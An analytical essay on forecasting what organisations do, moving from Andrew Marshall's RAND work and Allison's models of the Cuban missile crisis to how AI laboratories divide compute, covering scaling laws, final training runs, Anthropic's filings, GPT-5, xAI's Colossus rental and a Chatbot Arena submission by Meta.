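**Organisations overgeneralise from the past.** They turn one very good or very bad experience into a rule, then use that rule to dismiss other options as impossible. Marshall gives no example, but a plausible one is the French army's preference for carefully controlled battles in 1940, which grew out of its terrible losses in the First World War.

Marshall's RAND colleague James Schlesinger, later a defence secretary, made a related argument in *Organizational Structures and Planning* (1967). He complained that people picture a large organisation as a rational individual "writ large". As an organisation grows, it becomes disproportionately harder to explain what its leaders want, to give everyone compatible incentives and to get them to work together. Orders have to be simple, and sudden changes cause chaos. Officials just below the top also press their leaders to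 commit early to long programmes, because the next leaders may be less sympathetic.

Schlesinger's account makes some of this rigidity look reasonable. If communication takes a lot of time and effort, a sensible planner would also give a large force simple rules and change them slowly. A forecaster might then be able to leave out internal bargaining and use a planner model with realistic costs of change. But this model and one that includes bargaining would give different forecasts when a weapon became useless. A planner would scrap the weapon as soon as the savings exceeded the cost of the change, whereas a service that had built its careers and identity around it might fight to keep it.

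### Forces designed by players and forces built by governments

Marshall's most direct evidence against the single-planner model came from a RAND planning game called SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation). A Red team and a Blue team started with forces like the historical ones, then decided what to buy, keep and scrap. The rules limited, among other things, how they could divide their budgets between missions.

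Even with those rules, the players designed forces that were too good to be realistic. They spent money more efficiently than real governments do, and their forces reflected one coherent policy. They dropped ineffective weapons unusually quickly. They also replaced equipment so fast that procurement and research took a much larger share of their budgets than in real life, while operations, maintenance and manpower took a smaller one. Marshall was struck by the contrast with the "messy, complicated force postures" of the real world.

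Marshall reports no figures from the game, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was. The gap also has at least two possible explanations. The players did not have to please admirals, protect careers or persuade a legislature, which supports Marshall. But a game can also leave out real costs of scrapping a weapon, such as retraining its crews and closing its factory, which even a single rational planner would have to pay. SAFE is good evidence that real governments do not behave like a planner who can change course cheaply. To show that bargaining made the difference, RAND would have needed a game with realistic costs and still only one player on each side.

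Marshall's work on NATO has the opposite problem, because an alliance of several governments obviously has no single planner. He spent 19 months in Paris from August 1963, studying whether the alliance had enough war supplies. Western Europe's NATO members were spending about $20 billion a year on defence, roughly four-fifths of Soviet spending, but their forces seemed much weaker than this suggested. According to Schutte, Marshall blamed conflicting national aims, the inefficiency of many small programmes, and budgets that paid for too many people and too little new equipment. A forecaster who looked only at total defence spending would have missed all of this, but could have corrected for much of it by treating each country as a separate planner.

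### Why the limit is four to five years

Marshall's time limit follows from his point that existing programmes take up most of each year's defence budget. Those commitments help a forecaster look further ahead when leaders need longer to redirect the money.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that leaders can redirect 15% of the previously committed spending each year. The share that past decisions still determine after *n* years is then

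0.85ⁿ,

which is about 44% after five years, 20% after ten and 9% after fifteen. Real programmes end in larger steps, but the calculation shows why there is no sharp boundary. Marshall gives no derivation for "four to five years" and does not say exactly how much of the budget is free. He thought that knowing about research programmes would help somewhat with longer forecasts, but not enough for confidence ten to fifteen years ahead.

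The figure would be different for an organisation that signs shorter contracts or replaces its equipment faster. It also applies only if the forecaster knows what the organisation has committed to. In 1965, someone who knew of every Soviet order might have predicted the rapid missile build-up of the next three years, but someone who saw only finished silos would have missed it, even though it fell well within Marshall's limit.

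A trend line can stay accurate for much longer than five years, even after the old commitments have run out, if leaders keep making similar decisions. But it doesn't show when they will stop, which is why Marshall wanted a model of how they decide. He admitted that this required an understanding of military decision-making "that we do not have". One could reasonably conclude that planners should rely less on long-range forecasts, at least until somebody builds a model that works.

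### The theory of the firm behind Marshall's proposal

Marshall suggested starting with *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. Herbert Simon, their colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had argued that people lack the knowledge and mental capacity to find the best option in a complicated situation, so they look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. According to Schutte, Marshall later said that Cyert and March's book had influenced his understanding of organisations more than any other.

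Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things, whereas standard economic theory treated it as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. The coalition's members never fully settle their disagreements. They set separate targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit, and deal with whichever target the firm is currently missing. If sales fall short, managers first look for a solution close to the problem, perhaps in the sales department, and stop when they find one that works. In good years the firm builds up spare resources, which Cyert and March called slack, and these help keep members satisfied in bad years.

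Targets also adapt. In a simple version of the theory,

new target = *a* × old target + *b* × the firm's last result + *c* × similar firms' last result,

where the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a firm that aimed for 100, achieved 90 and saw its competitors achieve 110 would next aim for 99. To use this equation, a forecaster has to know the weights and which competitors the managers watch.

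Cyert and March showed that such a model could predict real decisions, at least in one small setting. They studied a department of a large store and wrote down the rules its buyer used to set prices. For a standard item, he divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $5 would sell for $7.95. A computer program that followed the rules predicted about 95% of nearly 200 ordinary prices to the cent, and did almost as well on markdowns.

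The result is impressive, but the buyer made the same kind of decision repeatedly, and the researchers could watch him. Neither was true of a Soviet decision to build a new class of missile. In a later article, *The fog of strategy*, Augier and Marshall acknowledge that war differs from business competition, since companies do not kill each other, but argue that the comparison still helps because both involve competing organisations. The difference matters less for AI companies, which are firms themselves.

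### Allison's models and the blockade of Cuba

The best-known version of these ideas came from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In the mid-1960s he took notes for a group of academics and officials there that discussed how bureaucracy affects government decisions. Marshall attended a few of the meetings and followed the rest through Allison's papers, then invited him to RAND in the summer of 1967. Allison later called Marshall the main intellectual force behind his organisational model. Allison's book *Essence of Decision* (1971) therefore develops Marshall's view, and we shouldn't count it as independent support.

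Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis with three models. In October 1962 American officials discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers considered an air strike on the missile sites, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

**The rational actor model** treats the United States as one decision-maker comparing its options. Doing nothing would have left the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have started a nuclear war. A blockade showed resolve in waters where the American navy was much stronger, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether to escalate. On this model, Kennedy chose the blockade because it was the best option.

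**The organisational process model** focuses on what large organisations were prepared to do. Kennedy was interested in a limited strike on the missiles alone, but the air force based its advice on existing plans for a much larger attack, with hundreds of flights against airfields and other targets as well. It also classed the missiles as mobile, so some seemed more likely to escape, and its commanders would not promise to destroy them all. The limited strike looked less attractive partly because of how the air force had prepared it. Allison reports that later in the crisis, civilian experts thought a limited strike more feasible than Kennedy had believed when he made his choice.

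**The governmental politics model** treats a decision as the result of bargaining between people with different jobs, interests and influence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military chiefs wanted an air strike. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara argued for a blockade, and the president's brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. According to Schutte, President Kennedy later said that he would have chosen an air strike if he had been forced to decide within the first 48 hours. The debate lasted several days, which gave the supporters of a blockade time to persuade him.

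Each explanation is plausible, and they could all be partly true. Kennedy's change of mind fits the politics model, but it also fits a careful person reconsidering after learning more. The case is a poor test of the models, though it illustrates them well, because Allison already knew the outcome when he applied them. A forecaster at the start of the crisis would have needed to know the air force's plans, the views of a dozen advisers and how much time Kennedy would have.

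### Objections from Krasner, Bendor and Hammond

The political scientist Stephen Krasner attacked the theory in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He pointed out that a president appoints the heads of the main departments, decides whom to listen to and can change an organisation's procedures when he cares enough. If officials appear to have their own policy, the president may have allowed it or may have conflicting aims himself. Krasner also worried that if bureaucracy determines what governments do, voters can hardly hold leaders responsible for it.

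The American missiles in Turkey are a useful test of this disagreement. In Allison's account, Kennedy had wanted them removed before the crisis and was angry to find them still there, which suggests that officials had ignored him. But in his surviving order from August 1962, Kennedy only asked what could be done to remove them. Turkey objected, and he does not seem to have pressed the matter. This supports Krasner, as does the burst of new weapons programmes under Stalin.

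One reply to Krasner is that leaders have limited time. Kennedy could follow the blockade closely because it dominated his attention for days, but no leader can give that attention to thousands of routine decisions about maintenance, training and procurement. Krasner's argument is therefore stronger for dramatic choices than for the slow build-up of forces that Marshall wanted to forecast. It also gives long-range forecasters little help, because if the leader's values decide everything, someone forecasting fifteen years ahead has to know who the leader will be.

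Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond made a more technical criticism in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992). They accepted that organisations matter but argued that Allison had not reasoned carefully from his assumptions to his conclusions. His model of a rational actor was too simple. Serious theories of rational choice allow for several goals, for uncertainty, and for each side anticipating the other's moves, so the failure of his simple version does not show that these theories fail. The same criticism applies to Marshall, who compared real armies with an omniscient planner.

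Bendor and Hammond also questioned Allison's view that organisations following simple routines will behave in simple, rigid ways. A chess program can follow fairly simple rules and still play games that are hard to predict. Routines can make an organisation more capable too, because its members can coordinate without working everything out from scratch. Bendor and Hammond thought Allison's governmental politics model contained too many factors. If the outcome depends on everyone's interests, skill, position and relationships, it is hard to say which result would prove the model wrong.

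This means a forecaster can't simply apply Allison's book, but it doesn't rule out a better organisational model. Bendor and Hammond wanted theorists to state how many people decide, whether they share goals, what they know and how well they reason, and then work out what follows.

### Explaining decisions and predicting them

Critics often say that organisational models explain decisions afterwards but seldom predict them. Unless a model specifies beforehand which group will win, it can explain either outcome. If a navy keeps its battleships, we can point to the admirals who wanted them, and if it scraps them, we can point to the aviators who wanted the money.

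In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), Edward Rhodes tested whether the US Navy's spending shifted depending on whether its professional head had made his career in aircraft, submarines or surface ships. It should shift if officials favour the part of the organisation they come from, but Rhodes found that it did not. This counts against the popular rule that officials' positions determine their views, but is compatible with Marshall's belief that each part of a military manages to protect its share, whoever is in charge.

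Budget studies have had more success. In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky examined 56 civilian agencies of the US government between 1947 and 1963. Most agencies asked for a fairly constant percentage of the previous year's budget, and Congress granted a fairly constant percentage of the request. These two rules fitted the data closely, but the percentages sometimes changed suddenly, and the rules did not predict when. This organisational model explained why budgets followed a steady trend, but its forecasts were not much better than those made by extending the trend. A model that predicted the sudden changes would have been far more useful.

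Marshall and his colleagues tried to move from explanation to prediction. In 1967 a Pentagon official, Ivan Selin, asked Marshall how to forecast Soviet reactions to changes in American forces, and Marshall assembled a team that included March and two Harvard business professors. In 1969 Allison and Marshall wrote a RAND paper whose title referred to both explanation and prediction. But the air force never approved a longer study that Marshall had proposed with the economist Sidney Winter. Augier and Marshall also note that RAND never set up the department of organisational behaviour that Marshall and Schlesinger wanted. The research programme was much smaller than the one proposed in the 1966 paper.

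### Whether the Office of Net Assessment forecast better than its rivals

Marshall had the chance to put his ideas into practice as the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small group that compared American forces with those of rivals over the long term. He ran it from 1973 to 2015. If his approach produced better forecasts than other methods, the Office's record should show it.

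Most of that record is secret. In *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), the political scientist Michael Desch counted roughly 25 net assessments. The Pentagon had declassified one of them, a 1992 report on how new technology was changing war. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official quoted in The New York Times (2025), wrote that some of the Office's work went to "only one or two consumers".

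The Office's supporters mainly cite its forecast about China. In CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked for Marshall, credits the Office with recognising in the 1990s that China meant to build forces that could challenge the United States. Most of Washington then expected China to become a cooperative power. The forecast looks good, but Desch replies that plenty of other strategists reached the same conclusion without Marshall's methods. He also notes that the Office reportedly provided about 40% of the budget of Krepinevich's think tank.

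Other stories about Marshall's foresight are harder to assess. The Nation's *The Man From ONA* repeats a claim that in the early 1980s he told his staff that a new epidemic would be much bigger than people realised. Perhaps he did, but anyone who speculates about many subjects over four decades will sometimes be right. To judge his foresight, we would also need to know about the warnings that proved wrong.

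Marshall's record on the Soviet Union, the Office's main subject for its first two decades, looks mixed. He suspected that the CIA was underestimating the military's share of the Soviet economy, and in 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. This was a success for the sceptics, but it corrected an estimate of current spending, mostly because Soviet weapons cost more to make than the CIA had thought. The higher costs implied that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the agency had assumed, whereas Marshall had warned in 1972 that the Soviet Union was catching up by using its resources more efficiently than the United States.

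Desch adds that Marshall did not apply his own theory consistently. If internal bargaining largely determined Soviet forces, those forces revealed little about Soviet leaders' intentions, yet Marshall often took an alarming view of Soviet aims. In his early work he also doubted that the two sides were simply reacting to each other's weapons, but in 1999 he wrote that every new weapon leads to a new defence. So even if the Office forecast well, it would be hard to know how much the organisational approach contributed.

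Its defenders can fairly say that forecasting was only part of its job. Marshall wanted to identify long-term problems and opportunities, and he generally avoided telling defence secretaries what to do. An assessment can help a secretary ask better questions even without dated predictions that anyone could score.

The CIA's record has at least received more public scrutiny. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, describes how its Office of National Estimates began reviewing old estimates in the early 1950s to see where they had gone wrong, and did more of these reviews each year. The CIA later published *Watching the Bear*, a collection of papers from a Princeton conference on its analysis of the Soviet Union. Accuracy was still hard to score because many estimates used vague language. Nobody has published a study that checks the two offices' forecasts on the same questions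 against what happened.

In March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment and reassign its staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). He also asked for a plan to rebuild it in a different form. Desch called for a systematic review of the Office's work in 2014, but most of the assessments such a review would need are still classified.

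## How a laboratory's choices determine what its compute produces

Once a laboratory has decided how large a language model will be and how much text it will train on, researchers can use a formula to predict the model's error on new text fairly accurately before training starts. However, the formula takes those decisions as inputs, and laboratories with similar amounts of compute can decide quite differently.

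### What a scaling law predicts

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28.

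Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. On a fixed compute budget, a laboratory that trains a larger model must therefore use less text. To test this trade-off, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher, on nearly five times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
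|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla, the smaller model, also did better on a broad set of exam questions, averaging 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It used about 17% more compute, but spending that extra compute on more text for Gopher would have lowered Gopher's predicted loss only to 1.98. Matching Chinchilla with a model of Gopher's size would have taken about 750 billion tokens and more than twice Chinchilla's compute.

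The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Making a model 1% larger takes as much extra compute as training it on 1% more text, so at the best split of compute between the two, both changes should reduce the loss equally. For Gopher, 1% more text would have reduced the loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters.

These figures depend on the published constants, which turned out to be inaccurate. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI read the data points off one of DeepMind's charts and repeated the fit. The original constants matched the points poorly, and DeepMind would have needed hundreds of thousands of training runs to justify the narrow margins of error it stated. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower than Gopher's (1.97 compared with 2.00), but the gap is less than half as wide.

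An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, gave DeepMind a reason to make Gopher so large. It implied that laboratories should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was also trained on only 300 billion tokens. A single planner who trusted the 2020 formula would have built something like Gopher. Several laboratories shared this technical mistake, and there is no sign that internal bargaining caused it. A forecaster in 2021 would still have needed to know which formula the laboratories believed.

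A company that sells access to its models has another reason to depart from the formula's best split. A model half the size costs half as much to run. On the corrected fit, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but the company would recover the extra compute after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. A profit-maximising planner who expected heavy use would therefore choose the smaller model. A planner model can predict this decision well if the forecaster knows how much use the company expects.

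### From total compute to the final run

Scaling laws start from the compute in the final training run. Outsiders more often know how many chips a company has, or how much it spends on them. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs two shares:

final-run compute = total compute × research share × final-run share.

The research share is the part of total compute that a company uses to develop models rather than run them for users. The final-run share is the part of research compute that goes to the training runs that produce released models. The rest of research compute goes to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that the company never releases.

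Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models and $3 billion on training them. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, but it was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Training and research together were then $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 74%. The documents dated from September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

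Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5. From satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch AI assumed that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Final runs for all the models came to roughly half a billion dollars, or about 7% of OpenAI's total spending on compute.

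OpenAI might have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore made the same estimate for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP in each released model's final run and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

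Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed, in FLOP per second, that a run achieves. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour per chip. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because a company pays for research some months before the release.

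| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Final-run share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Z.ai spent 50% more than MiniMax on research compute, but apparently less on final runs. If OpenAI had spent the same share of its research compute budget on final runs as MiniMax did, it would have spent about $1.1 billion on them. A forecaster who knew exactly how much research compute a company had could therefore still be wrong about the final run by a factor of two.

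The differences between the three companies are much less certain than the finding that final runs are a minority of the spending. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding its video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the company's research spending on video. Z.ai's figure leaves out the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also put utilisation in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, at 5 to 20% in the article but 1 to 10% in its appendix. All these shares measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

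A profit-maximising planner might quite plausibly put only a tenth of research compute into models that the company can sell. By giving up all other research, OpenAI could have made its final runs about ten times larger, but only once. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods bring a sixfold improvement each year, which would exceed that tenfold gain within 16 months. Their estimate covers the whole industry, and a laboratory can copy some improvements from its rivals, but someone has to do the experiments first.

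Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. A sensible planner at such a company would then choose a higher final-run share. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train its own. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether a planner model could predict the share.

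### Anthropic's growing research share

Anthropic's public share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gives a clearer view of the research share at a leading laboratory. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion, about 3.8 times as much, in the first half of 2026.

To estimate how much of this went on research, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The remainder covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. By this estimate, it rose from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion, a factor of about 4.9, and its share of total compute rose from 52% to 66%. A forecaster who assumed that research had grown in line with total compute would have underestimated its growth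 by about a fifth.

The estimate does not separate final runs from other research. If final runs kept the same share of the total, spending on them also grew by a factor of 4.9. If their share fell from 20% to 10%, spending on them grew by a factor of only about 2.5, and if their share rose from 10% to 20%, by a factor of nearly ten. These percentages are hypothetical, but they are similar to those Denain and Wu found at real companies.

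The "research" category also covers more than model development. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Some of the extra "research" compute may therefore have gone to Claude's ordinary programming work.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute, because prices vary. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). About half went on short-term contracts, which the company said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So Anthropic's spending probably grew faster than its compute that quarter.

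Anthropic describes its allocation of compute much as an economist would describe a single planner. It manages all its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. One routine from 2025 fits this description because it used chips that would otherwise have been idle, as any planner would want. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of the Amazon chips Anthropic was using ran Claude for users. In the evening Anthropic used some of them for training, which it paused during the day when demand rose.

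This account may not match what happens in practice, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between research and customers.

According to its accounts, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. Anthropic also states that customers wanted more compute than it had. A planner who cared only about that year's profit would probably have moved chips from research to serving customers.

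But the average exaggerates what Anthropic would have gained. If the company raised its usage limits, subscribers who had hit them would use more compute without paying more than their fixed monthly fee. A planner who cared about later years might also prefer research. The commentator thezvi interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is true, a very high research share could maximise profit.

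Almost any research share can look profit-maximising if the company looks far enough ahead and expects enough from research. A forecaster can therefore use a planner model to predict the share only if they know the company's time horizon and how much it expects research to achieve, and both are largely facts about the people who run it.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover). This duty alone doesn't show that Anthropic divided its compute differently from how a pure profit-maximiser would have.

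Anthropic's compute shortage in 2026 was partly the result of a forecasting error rather than a choice. According to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth that year, but by May was on a path to 80-fold. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so even a perfectly rational planner with the same forecast would have run short.

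### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, such as coding and search, but its final training run probably used less compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then learn to follow instructions, solve problems and behave in particular ways (post-training). Until 2024, most laboratories used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more useful.

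In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, a laboratory spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The real saving varies by task, and the estimate rests on limited data.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but a model that large would have needed more time and compute, more experiments and more high-quality training problems. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training on a smaller model as time and compute allowed, and then released it.

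OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone who used this total to forecast the size of the next final training run would have predicted a larger run than the last, but it was smaller.

By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models across the industry had used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs had meanwhile been growing about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that period. Some companies did train much larger models, such as Epoch AI's example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these were not clearly better. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth of the largest runs would therefore have badly overestimated the compute behind the best models, but not necessarily their capability, because better methods made up for much of the difference.

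A profit-maximising planner would probably have made GPT-5 in much the same way. Post-training gave a better return on each extra dollar, OpenAI would have lost customers by delaying, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. GPT-4.5 is harder to explain this way. OpenAI probably began training it around May 2024, some months before releasing its first reasoning model. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers that July. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

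With hindsight, OpenAI could have spent that money better. But nobody knew in early 2024 how well the new methods would work, and a sensible planner might have paid for both in case one failed. Competition between a pre-training team and a reasoning team could also have led to the same spending. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know who argued for each project and what they expected from it.

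Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its reasoning was mostly technical. By one estimate, laboratories were increasing post-training compute as much as tenfold every four months. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows at that rate, the two are equal after eight months. Any further increase then requires much more total compute, so training compute should start to grow quickly again.

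OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction is hard to check. OpenAI declined to publish the training compute for GPT-4 in 2023, and the figure for GPT-4.5 is an estimate. The ranges Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5 allow anything from 86 million to nearly 400 million chip-hours. Without a figure from OpenAI, outsiders could confirm the prediction only if GPT-6 used several times as much compute as GPT-4.5. They would also have to agree on what to count. If a larger model writes training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the larger model's training belongs in the total.

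### xAI's chips and who uses them

Elon Musk's xAI is a good test of what a large stock of chips achieves, because it built one so quickly. Its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, where it trained its Grok models, grew to over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost around $500 million to train. That is slightly more than its estimate for GPT-4.5, and so probably more than OpenAI spent on the final training run of GPT-5.

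The extra compute did not give xAI a clear lead. In its 2025 evaluations, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with wide, overlapping margins of error. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Grok 4 scored about 16% and GPT-5 about 10%. GPT-5 also came out a month later. Still, xAI was only about two years old and could hardly have caught up with the leading laboratories without so much compute.

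In May 2026 xAI, which had merged with Musk's rocket company to form SpaceXAI, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* suggests that the data centre's mixture of chip types was one reason. When thousands of chips train one model together, all of them usually have to finish each step before any can start the next, so slower chips hold up faster ones. The mixture matters less when the chips run finished models, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. It did not make training impossible, since xAI had already trained Grok models there.

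Another likely reason is money. The Decoder infers that Grok alone could not justify the cost of the facility. SpaceXAI was about to sell shares to the public, and Musk said it was training the next Grok at a newer site, Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reports that the rental could bring in up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. In September the maximum was $84.5 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

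Of these decisions, the rental looks most like what a profit-maximising planner would do. Earlier that year Musk had called Anthropic "evil", but he rented it a whole data centre when the chips were worth more to Anthropic than for Grok. A forecaster who relied on his public statements would have got this wrong. The rental is less clearly profitable if the chips help Anthropic take customers from Grok, because a planner would have to subtract those losses from the rent. It is also unclear whether a planner would have built Colossus 1 with several types of chip. Mixing them makes training harder, but waiting for enough of one type might have delayed xAI by months.

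A forecaster who counts chips by owner can credit them to the wrong laboratory. From May 2026, such a count would have credited Colossus 1 to xAI, although Anthropic was renting it, mainly to raise customers' usage limits for Claude. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, so the extra capacity may also have freed other chips for research. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably goes to organisations other than the leading laboratories, so many chips should not be credited to any of them.

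Even a correct list of users could soon be out of date. After the initial rental periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A forecast of Grok's capability in 2028 therefore depends partly on whether SpaceXAI takes its chips back, which may depend on how well Grok is selling by then.

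## What benchmark scores show about a laboratory's capability

Benchmark scores measure the performance of the models a laboratory produces, whereas chip counts and FLOP measure its inputs. If a laboratory wastes compute on failed experiments or builds a model of the wrong size, its next model will score lower than it could have. Scores therefore seem to reflect the organisation's effect already, so a forecaster who starts from them might have less need to model the organisation.

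Benchmark scores largely reflect the decisions a laboratory has already made, so nobody has to know how OpenAI divided its compute to see that GPT-5 codes better than GPT-4.5. But scores can't reflect decisions the laboratory hasn't made yet. Developers also influence published scores by choosing what to train for, which version to submit and when to release it, and evaluators do so by choosing how to run the model and what counts as success. A forecaster who doesn't know about these choices can easily mistake their effects for differences in capability.

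### Choosing the version to submit

Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, is one of the best-known public rankings of language models. A visitor types a request, reads anonymous answers from two models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. Ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

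where A and B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model Llama 4 Maverick and reported an Arena score of 1417, which ranked it second. The score came from an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the public version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

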